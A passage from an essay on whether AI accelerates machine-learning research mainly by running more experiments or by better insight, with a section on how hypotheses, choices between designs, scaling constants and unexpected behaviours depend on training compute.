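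The public evidence fits somewhat better with AI speeding up research through more experiments than through better insight. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its model Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Einstein's strength was closer to that kind of judgement than to carrying out experiments. A company could test the two explanations directly by giving the same compute to teams with weaker and stronger AI systems and counting the improvements each team finds.

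### The four jobs in machine learning

Researchers can form hypotheses mostly by reasoning. Theorists derived µP on paper, and anyone could have calculated the memory that multi-query attention saves. But coming up with ideas already took little compute, so better insight at this stage saves little unless the new ideas are much more likely to work.

Choosing between hypotheses is harder without experiments. A calculation can rule out a design that will become unstable or run out of memory. Small tests can decide between the remaining designs if one is better at every size, or if the trend is clear enough to extrapolate. When two designs are close, or the difference depends on something that only large models have, a company needs a run at or near full scale. A better researcher could save a lot of compute by recognising which choices need a run that large.

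Researchers can usually measure a constant with small training runs. Theorists can't yet derive the constants in realistic scaling laws, but researchers can fit them using small models. With suitable rules, they can also carry the best learning rate over from small models to large ones. Extrapolation can still go wrong, but a company can check it against its next large model, which it would train anyway.

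Small training runs can reveal unexpected behavior. Cohen and colleagues found the edge of stability in networks far smaller than today's language models, and thinking more about such runs could reveal other surprises. But if something happens only in very large models, and no theory gives a reason to expect it, researchers have to train a very large model to discover it.
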